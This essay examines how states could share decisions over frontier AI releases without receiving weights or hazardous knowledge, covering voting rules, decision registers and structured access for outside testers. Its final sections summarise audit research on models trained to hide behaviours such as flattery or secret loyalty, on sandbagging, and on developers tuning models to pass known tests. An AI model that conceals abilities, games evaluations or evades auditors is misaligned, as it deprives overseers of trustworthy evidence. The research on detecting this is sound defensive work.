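# Sharing decisions about frontier AI without sharing dangerous capabilities

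## What it means to have a say over AI without having the AI

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, but the models affect people everywhere else too. Governments and citizens elsewhere have begun to ask for a say in how companies develop these models and when they release them. A common objection is that a real say requires handing over the technology, which would spread dangerous capabilities.

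Barbados has no frontier AI developer. Suppose an American company finishes a new model, and several dozen states, including Barbados, vote on whether the company may release it. Could Barbados vote sensibly without ever possessing the model? Its government already asks for something in this direction. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects eleven governments' statements from the General Assembly that September. In one, Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley called for rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

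### Who decides now

Private companies mostly decide what AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). In late 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The strongest models that anyone can download come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview too risky for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and instead chose around 40 technology firms and some other institutions to receive it. The magazine UN Today noted that Anthropic made this choice without a government mandate or international oversight.

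A developer answers to its host state, the country with legal and physical power over the company and the computers that run its model. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic's latest models offline, which the company thought unwarranted, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. The US government has that power over all three leading American developers, and the Chinese government has it over Chinese developers. Other governments have less power over developers. The European Union requires companies to explain in a written report why they are deploying a model, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Any large market can also set conditions of entry, but a small state has little it can withhold from a developer.

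Most countries cannot escape the problem by building their own frontier AI. No middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The policy newsletter Digital Watch lists chips, data centres, energy, skilled researchers, capital and access to supply chains among the things a country would need. Few countries have much part in writing the rules either. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), drawing on a United Nations count, reports that 118 of the 193 UN member states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, while seven countries took part in all of them.

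### What could spread

"Having the AI" can mean having any of three things, and they do harm in different ways.

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it on machines where the developer's rules and monitoring no longer apply, and no one can take the copy back. In 2023 Meta restricted the weights of its language model LLaMA to academics and others it approved case by case. A week later the weights had leaked onto a public file-sharing network. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, call the leak predictable. Any plan to give each voting state its own copy risks the same outcome, because Meta had also chosen who received the weights.

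Training methods are the algorithms, data choices and engineering a company uses to turn computing power into a model. A rival who learns them can build a comparable model and leave out the safeguards. Withholding part of a method may not help for long. Seger and colleagues describe how Google researchers published a technique for cloning styles in image generation but withheld the code because they feared people would use it to mislead. One person reproduced the technique in 11 days and published the result. Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than reproducing that technique did, so a leaked method would help a well-equipped competitor much more than a country such as Barbados.

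Hazardous knowledge is information, such as a weapon design or the details of an unpatched software flaw, that would help someone cause serious harm even without an AI model. For instance, AI tools for drug discovery can also find new toxins, and a list of those toxins would be dangerous even in the hands of someone without the tool. Safety testing can produce this kind of knowledge, which is a problem for anyone who wants voters to read the test results.

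Voting does not in itself transfer any of this, but the effect of a vote for release depends on the kind of release. The company may keep the model on its own machines and let customers or testers use it through a controlled interface, which *Sharing Powerful AI Models* (Shevlane) calls structured access. A vote in favour then leaves the weights where they were. If release means publishing the weights, a vote in favour makes them available to everyone, and no later vote can undo that.

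### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

The objection draws some of its force from a muddle about words. When companies promise to democratise AI they usually mean that more people will get it. Seger and colleagues separate four things that the phrase can mean:

- Democratising use is making AI easy for many people to use. Microsoft's plan to put AI into every application is an example.
- Democratising development is helping more people to design and build AI. More than 1,000 volunteers around the world spent a year making BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
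- Democratising profits is spreading the money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, firms would bind themselves to donate a meaningful part of their profits in any year when those profits passed a threshold such as 1% of world economic output.
- Democratising governance is spreading influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared.

The first three meanings concern access, which can be good or bad. Few people would gain from using a drug-discovery tool themselves, while many could suffer if a poisoner had it. A designated team could run the tool under controls, and everyone could still have the medicines. Somebody therefore has to decide how far access should go, and the fourth meaning concerns who decides. The people affected may well choose restriction. Societies already restrict some medicines, regulate laboratories that hold dangerous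 material and limit nuclear weapons by treaty. Seger and colleagues argue that in such a case governance "takes precedence" over the other three, because widening access has democratic value only where the people affected want it.

This also answers a familiar defence of open release. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology, and his company let anyone download its model. The model spread widely, but Stability AI made the decision to release it, and people who stood to be harmed had no more say than they would have had in a decision to keep it closed.

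Researchers also switch between these meanings. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) examined 506 machine-learning papers that used words such as "democracy" or "democratize". In the 213 that mentioned democratization, the word mostly meant easier access or lower cost, and three-quarters of those papers gave no goal for it.

The argument shows that many people can help govern frontier AI even if only a few have access to it, but it doesn't show that voters would know enough to govern it well. Citizens who support prescription rules can rely on regulators who have examined the drugs, but few regulators have yet examined frontier models.

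A share in governance will not satisfy every government that complains of exclusion, because many also want the technology. In the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix gathered, Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and India asserted each nation's right to develop its own models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Mottley wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The World Internet Conference recommends a "controllable and secure" mechanism for moving algorithms, computing power and data to countries that started late. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that at the Security Council the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister rejected the role of "mere users", though she also complained about receiving norms that her country had not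 helped to write. A vote would address her complaint about norms but would do less to make her country more than a user of AI.

### Informed, consulted, able to block, able to vote

People use "a say" for at least four positions, and the differences in power between them are large.

- To be informed is to receive facts about a decision that someone else makes. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.
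- To be consulted is to give a view that the decision-maker may ignore. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. For 111 of the countries there it was their first discussion of AI anywhere, the Secretary-General said, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).
- To hold a veto is to be able to stop something alone. At a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026 an interviewer asked Mottley whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a laboratory's models in an emergency. She agreed and said it had to be a condition of the sale.
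- To hold a vote is to have a counted share in a joint decision, and possibly to lose. A citizen in a referendum has one, and so would Barbados in the case imagined above.

Only a veto and a vote are decision rights, meaning recognised powers to approve, block or change a decision.

Mottley's veto is a useful example because it doesn't require having the model's weights, but it covers only what Barbados buys. It wouldn't stop someone in another country from running an AI agent that hacks a Barbadian bank, a case the same interviewer had also asked about. To protect against that, Barbados would need a say over the model's release or over how the developer contains its models.

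If the veto were widened to cover release everywhere and all 193 UN members held one, the most reluctant government would set policy for the rest. Under a simple majority vote, Barbados would have one vote in 193, which is fair enough by the usual standards of international bodies but would rarely change the result.

Even the Finnish call stops short of either. It asks UN members to look into founding an international body that would write standards, make verification possible and convene governments once models passed certain levels of capability. Those meetings would only be consultation unless the governments could make decisions there. Twenty-two leaders signed the call at its launch, but not those of the United States or China, the two governments best able to compel a frontier developer.

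### States and publics

A say over AI may belong to a state or to its public, and the two may disagree. Nigeria told the General Assembly that it would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia", and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued against giving governments any control over AI innovation. Either government might vote for a release that many of its citizens would oppose, or against one that many would support. A rule of one state, one vote also counts unelected governments.

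Seger and colleagues focus on the people affected and describe several ways to hear from them. Legislation and regulation already exist, but they have democratic authority only in democratic societies. Open online consultations tend to attract volunteers who are not representative of the wider population. A citizens' assembly draws its members by lot so that they resemble that population, and lets them question experts. Meta has run such deliberations on its own policy questions on a nearly global scale. An assembly's conclusions are only advisory unless the company or government that convened it has agreed to be bound by them.

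Secrecy further separates governments from citizens. A government can clear a few officials to read sensitive test results but can't clear a whole electorate, so citizens would have to rely on a summary, or on a trusted intermediary that sees the evidence and reports its conclusions.

### Two opposed claims

The first claim is that a state or a public can share in decisions about a model without receiving its weights, training methods or hazardous knowledge. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) offers a modest version, in which laboratories publish a register of their decisions for every release. Outsiders could then hold a company to its own record, and competitors would learn little, because the register contains "governance information rather than capability information".

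One objection is that a voter who cannot inspect the technology only ratifies what its owners propose. The developer has most of the facts needed to decide whether to release a model, such as how much it would help an attacker and whether its safeguards hold. Companies increasingly justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to deploy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers supply these cases themselves. A delegate with no other information cannot tell a sound case from a poor one, and can only vote based on how much they trust the developer. The vote is then a nominal voice, a formal role that does not change what is decided.

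In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Konstantinos Komaitis (2026) comes close to this second view but does not adopt it. He argues that a government cannot meaningfully determine how AI should be used if it relies entirely on the companies that develop it, though he does not think every country will need a frontier laboratory. He says countries need their own evaluators with controlled access to the models, since an evaluator in Nairobi might notice a fault that a tester in Silicon Valley would miss. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) goes further, warning that countries that adopt foreign frontier systems accept dependency and give up control over how those systems are built and what values they embed. It recommends that mid-sized economies pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together.

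The disagreement is largely about whether inspecting a model requires owning a copy. If it does, the second claim is right and the original objection stands, because every serious voter would need one. If outsiders can learn enough through controlled access, or from people they have good reason to believe, the first claim holds. Owning a copy would not be enough in any case, because a ministry that had the weights but nobody able to test them would be little better prepared to vote than before.

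## Choosing which decisions to share and what voters need to know

Voters need different facts for different decisions. To decide whether a company may publish a model's weights, they have to know how much harm a stranger could do with them, but to decide what values the company should train into the model, they mostly have to read a document. Five decisions could plausibly be shared. For each one, voters can do without some of what the developer knows, usually the part that would help an attacker or a competitor.

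| Decision | The least a voter needs | What a voter does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The size and purpose of the run; problems still open from the previous model; test results that would halt the run | Algorithms, the data mix, engineering methods |
| Setting the model's intended values | The full text; who wrote it and who objected; how often the model departs from it in tests | Prompts that make the model break its rules |
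| Deploying the model through a controlled interface | How much harm it could help a user do, compared with tools people already have; how well the safeguards hold; who can withdraw it and how fast | Working attacks on the safeguards; unpatched flaws the model has found; the weights |
| Releasing the weights | What the model can do without its safeguards; how that compares with models anyone can already download; the fact that nobody can recall it | Exploits, toxins or weapon designs that came out of testing; an advance copy of the weights |
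| Pausing development | What prompted the proposal and who confirmed it; what would stop and for how long; the conditions for restarting; whether rivals would stop too | Details of the dangerous capability or of how the developer reached it |

Decisions about a model's values are the easiest to share. According to *Who Can Say No?*, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026 and gave the public six weeks to comment. One of its rules is that a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and reading that rule doesn't teach anyone how to build or misuse a model. Decisions about weights and training runs are harder to share.

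### Releasing the weights

When the vote is about a danger, voters need to know how large the danger is, which is different from knowing how to cause it.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Voters therefore need the model's test score with its safeguards removed, because the score with them on is not much use.

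Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published something close to this in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company's new model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of training and measured the difference. In its internal test, the model had to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version meant for release solved 81.0%.

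A government could vote using those two numbers and one more, the score of the best model already available for download. It would see that the precaution reduced the model's success rate by only about a tenth, leaving it still high. It would not learn how to exploit anything, and Moonshot could keep the exploits and the list of deleted data secret. However, Moonshot designed and ran the test, so a voter would need some other reason to believe the figures.

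The government would also have to be quick. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on 24 October and promised on its Kimi blog to release the weights by 4 November, eleven days later. It had planned the same interval in July for the earlier Kimi K3. While K3's weights were still pending, the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed the model's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models. Expert bodies can therefore produce some of what a voter needs in a short time, but several dozen governments could hardly read it, consult and vote in eleven days, so a shared decision would need a longer notice period.

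### Starting a training run

When a company asks to start a training run, nobody can test the model because it doesn't exist yet. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, includes a draft treaty with a rule for this case. Member countries would need approval for any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations, and would have to accept oversight to check that the new model could not do much to automate AI research.

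Voters would gain little from seeing the training methods, which are a poor guide to what such a run will produce, even for the people who have them. Moonshot's engineers knew their own data and algorithms, and hacking ability still emerged as a side effect of general training. Voters would do better to ask what the developer will measure during the run and which results would make it stop.

They should also ask about the previous model. *Who Can Say No?* uses the term "review debt" for problems in one generation of models that nobody has properly assessed before work on the next begins. It proposes that laboratories publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a rule for what must be finished before the next step. A delegate with no technical training can understand a list of unfinished checks, but should be more careful when interpreting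 the times, because a long review can still be done badly.

However, someone on the voters' side does need to know about methods. As algorithms improve, companies can get a more capable model from the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold gradually allows stronger models. MacAskill's treaty lets the international project move the threshold, and whoever advises the voters on where to set it will need to know roughly how efficient the best methods have become. A few trusted advisers could know this without every delegation knowing it.

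### Who decided, and what the model can do

Much of what voters need is not about the model at all. Governance information covers who decided what, on which evidence, and who could have said no. Capability information covers what the model can do and how its developer got it to do that. The decision register in *Who Can Say No?* is designed to publish the governance information and hold back the rest. A laboratory would record each consequential decision before acting on it, under five headings:

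- the people who provided the evidence
- any objections raised in advance, and by whom
- the person who made the decision
- whether there was still a way to halt or reverse it
- the outcome

An independent supervisor working inside the laboratory would read the full record. The public would get a summary saying that the record exists, who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The evidence and the challengers' names would stay with the supervisor. Keeping the names private would let junior staff object without being punished for it. If the laboratory withheld anything else, it would have to give a reason and a time limit, and it could never hide the existence of a record.

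Suppose the Barbadian government reads in such a summary that the chief executive overrode someone's objection to a release. It now knows whom to question and has grounds to vote no until it gets an answer, but it still doesn't know whether the objection was serious. A laboratory might also follow a careful procedure and approve a dangerous model anyway. Governance information lets voters judge how a company makes decisions, but they also need some capability information to judge a particular release.

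The register has no obvious level of access for a foreign government with a vote. The public summary gives such a voter too little information because it leaves out the evidence, and the full record contains secrets that several dozen delegations could not be relied on to keep. A workable compromise might be to give these governments the summary and the supervisor's conclusions about the evidence.

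Governance information can do harm too. A published list of who can stop what shows an outsider whom to bribe or threaten, and a record of a decision may describe a weakness in the system. *Who Can Say No?* concedes both points. Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

Capability information varies much more in how dangerous it is and in how long it stays dangerous.

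- Scores and comparisons are fairly safe. AISI publishes how many tasks each model solves, how far it gets through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and what an attempt costs. An attacker could use this to choose a model, but would learn little about how to attack anything.
- Ways around safeguards are more dangerous. If a developer runs the model on its own machines, a prompt that defeats the safeguards works until the developer fixes the problem. Voters need to know that such prompts exist and how hard testers found it to discover them, but not the wording.
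- Details of software flaws are dangerous until users have installed the repair, and even the repair can give the flaw away. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each.
- Toxins and weapon designs may stay dangerous indefinitely, because nobody can send out a software update against a poison.
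- Weights and training methods are dangerous for as long as they offer something that people cannot get elsewhere.

### How long a secret lasts

When a developer withholds a model's weights, people can get similar ones elsewhere quite soon. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best downloadable model's score on a general index of ability and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

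The figure of about three months depends on when the gap is measured. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day. Raschka gives a lag at release of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. He also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case secrets inside the laboratories last longer than these lags.

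The answer also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. For hacking, which matters more to someone worried about misuse, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap at the upper end of the July range. None of these figures measures the lag in biology, which could be quite different.

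A thief who stole Claude Fable 5.1 in December 2026 would therefore gain little general ability over someone who had downloaded Kimi for free, though perhaps somewhat more skill at hacking. Secrecy still matters because a lag of even a few months helps defenders. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Giving copies of each new model to dozens of voting states could reduce that time to almost nothing.

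A short lag also limits how long voting can usefully take. If a council took six months to approve a deployment, anyone might by then be able to download a model about as capable. But a short lag makes some secrecy easier to accept. A company could withhold details of a model's training or safeguards until open models caught up, and then have to justify withholding them any longer. The register's time limits would suit this well. Toxins and weapon designs would need separate treatment, since they don't become any safer to publish when an equally capable open model is released.

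The lag is partly a choice. According to Maier, Moonshot said publicly that it did not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Another developer could choose differently, or Moonshot could change its mind. A vote that covered only American companies would leave that decision to Chinese developers and their government, and would control a given level of ability for only months.

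### Who could pass or block a decision

Well-informed voters can still be powerless if the voting rule favors others. MacAskill's proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", is specific enough to check. He named it after the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would contract companies to develop AGI, and its members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

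The United States would hold 52% of the equity. Eight other founders would hold 15% between them: the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 10% would be for countries in good standing, roughly those that have not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

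A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which company to hire, what limits to set on the model's intended values, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

Votes follow equity, but it is not clear how much of the equity votes. Under Forethought's draft treaty, companies get no votes for the shares they buy. The treaty doesn't settle whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. Influence over decisions appears there as a benefit of membership, on top of what non-members in good standing receive, which suggests that non-members would not vote. But the proposal's summary gives the US 52% of votes, and that figure is right only if all the equity votes. The answer makes a large difference:

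| Equity that votes | Total points | US share of votes | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, with countries buying the whole 23% | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Founders, and countries that buy the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| Founders, and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The US alone has at least two thirds of the votes whenever the voting equity totals 78 points or less. This would probably be the case at the start, before other countries had bought many shares. It would still be the case later if companies bought most of the 23%, because their shares carry no votes.

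If all equity carries votes, the allies have more power. The US and the eight other founders together hold 67 points, a third of a point more than they need. If any other founder with a stake larger than that margin refused, the US would need support from countries outside the founding group.

As a second check, every version requires a minimum number of founders to agree to a major decision. The US needs five of the other eight, so any four can block it, however little equity they hold. If the eight had equal stakes, four of them would together own 7.5% of the project. In the versions where the US already has two thirds of the votes, this requirement is the only check on it.

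The proposal's summary and longer explanation both include the requirement, but the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. If governments signed that text and only founders voted, the US could deploy a model, publish its weights or amend the treaty without any ally's vote. MacAskill presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, so this is most likely an oversight, but it is the first thing an ally's lawyers should notice.

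No major decision can pass without the US under any of these readings, because the others hold at most 48 points and need about 67. They can stop a deployment, but they need US agreement to start one or to choose the model's values.

Barbados would have even less power. If all 193 UN members were in good standing, its equal share of the reserved equity would be about 0.03 of a percentage point, its small population would add almost nothing, and the equity may not carry a vote.

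The original Intelsat is some evidence that a dominant country will accept limits of this kind. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the 1964 agreement, which gave the US 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points on top of the American vote, so at least some European members had to agree. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. A later agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40%.

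Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, which might mean that the US accommodated its allies or that the allies saw little point in voting against it. Intelsat is also a weaker precedent than it looks for sharing decisions without sharing technology, because its members received free access to its inventions and technical data as well as a vote.

### A few decisions or many

MacAskill's plan deliberately gives the allies a say over only a few decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that this secures most of the benefits of an international project while leaving the US in charge from day to day. That makes the US more likely to join and the project less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. A short list also helps security, because each extra decision put to a vote means more people handling sensitive evidence. And it suits small states such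 as Barbados, which could prepare properly for five votes a year but could not supervise a laboratory every day.

The objection is that whoever controls the other decisions can settle the important questions before they come to a vote. *Who Can Say No?* points out that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. If the US majority chose the tests, the allies could vote freely on deployment but would see only the evidence those tests produced. The project would also have paid for the model by then, and a government that voted no would have to explain why that money should be wasted.

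The draft treaty has this problem. Its list of major decisions includes values, deployment and the release of weights, but not starting a training run or pausing, so the US could apparently decide both with its ordinary majority. A partial exception is that two thirds of the votes must approve the project's responsible scaling policy, the rules that tie a model's abilities to the precautions its developer must take. The allies could insist on including conditions for pausing in that policy, if they thought of it early enough and the US did not already have two thirds of the votes.

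Adding pauses to the list of major decisions wouldn't solve the problem, because training already under way continues until enough members vote to stop it, and the US could block any pause by itself. The power to block does favour caution in deployment decisions, because a model stays undeployed until enough members vote to deploy it.

One remedy is to approve training only up to a certain size or date, after which it stops unless the members renew their approval. Under the founders' rule, four founders could then halt a run by declining to renew. Another remedy is to agree on the trigger in advance. A separate note in Forethought's series proposes that the US pause frontier development for a month once AI crosses defined thresholds, and use the time to draft treaties with other countries. It leaves open whether anyone could enforce the pause. Both remedies would require more of the US than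 MacAskill's proposal does, and the main reason for keeping the list short was to make the US more willing to join.

Selling shares in the developers would avoid the need for a fixed list of decisions, because shareholders can try to influence anything a company does. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests letting foreign governments and citizens buy into AI companies, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. But its illustrative scheme has three classes of share, carrying one, ten and a thousand votes each, and the founders could hold the thousand-vote shares. The host government could also still block a product. Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, though he thinks they would plausibly have even less under a purely American project. A small holding of one-vote shares would probably give Barbados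 less influence than a place in a group of states able to block a release.

If the list stays short, two additions would weaken the objection about agendas. Any founder could have the right to put a question to a vote, and the decision register could cover earlier choices about tests and incidents as well as the release itself. Allies would be wise to ask for both before they sign, because amending the treaty is a major decision, which the US could block.

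## Letting outsiders test a model they do not hold

Allies who win the right to vote on a deployment still need evidence that doesn't come from the developer. They can get much of it by testing the model on the computers where it already runs. Under structured access, this works in four steps:

1. The developer gives the tester an account, often with wider permissions than a customer has.
2. The tester sends a query over the internet to the developer's computers.
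3. The model runs there, and only the answer travels back.
4. The developer logs the exchange, and can cap the number of queries or close the account.

The tester ends up with a file of questions and answers, while the developer keeps the weights. Shevlane suggests that testers could also write an analysis program for the developer to run on the model, much as medical researchers can analyse patient records without seeing them.

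The idea grew out of a debate about what AI researchers should publish. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that a model is both information and a tool, and withholding some of the information is a poor way to control the tool. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the code it needed to generate text. Users couldn't generate anything with it unless they found substitute code online, and then they could generate whatever they wanted. Developers can avoid this all-or-nothing outcome by letting people use a model remotely.

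Letting outsiders test a model they do not hold takes two kinds of control. Some limit who may use the model and for what, and others prevent users from getting around those limits by altering or copying it. Even without the weights, a user who collects enough of the model's answers can train an imitation on them, a technique known as distillation. This is one reason to cap the number of queries.

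Critics object that structured access concentrates power in whoever runs the interface. Shevlane replies that publishing the model wouldn't spread that power either, since users would still have no say over how others use it. Sharing that power would require governments or an independent body to set the rules of access. Until they do, a foreign tester depends on the developer for access and can lose it overnight, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos in 2026.

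Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what researchers needed from such an interface. They reviewed published papers, interviewed researchers and sorted access into five kinds: querying the model, training it further (fine-tuning), inspecting its internals, modifying them, and getting background information such as the training data. Most tests of what models could do needed only queries, though some fine-tuning beforehand was preferable. The researchers they interviewed doubted that this would be enough for later models, and said they often couldn't explain a result because they didn't know how the developer had built the model. One of the paper's recommendations was to keep old versions available so that researchers could repeat earlier tests.

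### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Each level includes everything in the one before. The last two columns of the table follow from what testers receive.

| Level | What testers get | What they can check | What they cannot check |
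|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (black-box) | Answers and written reasoning; a version without refusal training; the developer's standing instructions to the model; an outline of the safeguards; at least 20 working days | That the model can do a particular dangerous thing; how often the customers' version refuses | That the model cannot do something; that it has no hidden behaviour |
| 2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the testers' own data; the probability the model gives each word; the responses of its safety filters; a detailed account of the developer's test methods | How much ability appears after further training; which safeguard stopped a request | Whether the developer's full results match its summary; what happens inside the model |
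| 3 (white-box) | The model's internal calculations; the filters themselves; full internal test reports; a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 working days | Whether the developer's tests support its conclusions; whether the training data are as the developer described them | That no dangerous ability remains undiscovered |

The version without refusal training matters a great deal at level 1. When the customers' version gives a poor answer, testers can't easily tell whether it is refusing or lacks the knowledge. Testing the version without refusal training removes most of that doubt.

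Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer level 2 now. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, along with details of how the safeguards work. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

The European Union has made access partly an obligation. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" (quoted in Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026). This includes access to internal components and to versions without safeguards, where appropriate. The code doesn't define "appropriate" in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues read the code as requiring at least level 1, but accept that others could read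 it differently.

The code is more definite about time, and treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, testers can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. But 20 working days is four weeks, nearly a third of the roughly three months by which open models trailed closed ones in December 2026. The developer may also keep changing the model during those weeks, so the version on sale differs from the one the testers saw.

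A government outside the EU gains little directly from this promise, since it would first have to get its institute accepted as an evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that elsewhere, developers typically grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence when testing happens, what it covers and what testers publish.

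### Whether black-box testing is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so testers choose the ones they think will matter, and the results depend on their choices. Such tests can prove that a failure exists, but finding none proves very little. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

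Access to a model's internals allows other kinds of evidence. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. A tester with black-box access can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't seem to pander, while one with white-box access can check whether the model's internal calculations represent a user as conservative or liberal at all. Finding no trace of this would be better evidence that the model doesn't pander than any number of harmless conversations.

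Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers run whatever analysis they like through the developer's interface but cannot copy the weights. They say this allows every testing technique that full white-box access does. Testers could develop their methods on a mock model first, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors work inside the plants they inspect. So in principle, a voter does not need a copy of the model to inspect it as deeply as possible.

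Nobody has fully worked out how to build such an interface. Some combinations of the model's internal numbers would let a tester reconstruct the weights, so the developer has to be able to refuse a request. Someone else has to judge whether the refusal was justified, or the developer could use security as an excuse to block awkward tests.

Later experiments give the argument mixed support. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports substantial bias in models that looked nearly unbiased in a black-box test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought out deliberately hidden abilities more reliably than prompting or examining the models' internals did, although it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not hiding any.

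The main evidence on the other side comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Success rose to 58.0% with its best tool, a black-box one in which a second AI wrote many varied openings and the target model continued them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant.

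The white-box tools did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but on harder groups they helped little or hindered the agent. One tool, meant to make the target more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could find useful evidence that the agent then failed to use.

This result challenges the assumption that testers with deeper access automatically find more. It doesn't show that black-box testing is enough, because the best tool still failed in about four runs out of ten, and its advantage largely disappeared on the models that were hardest to audit. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and human experts might make better use of the internals. The experiment also tested for hidden behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge.

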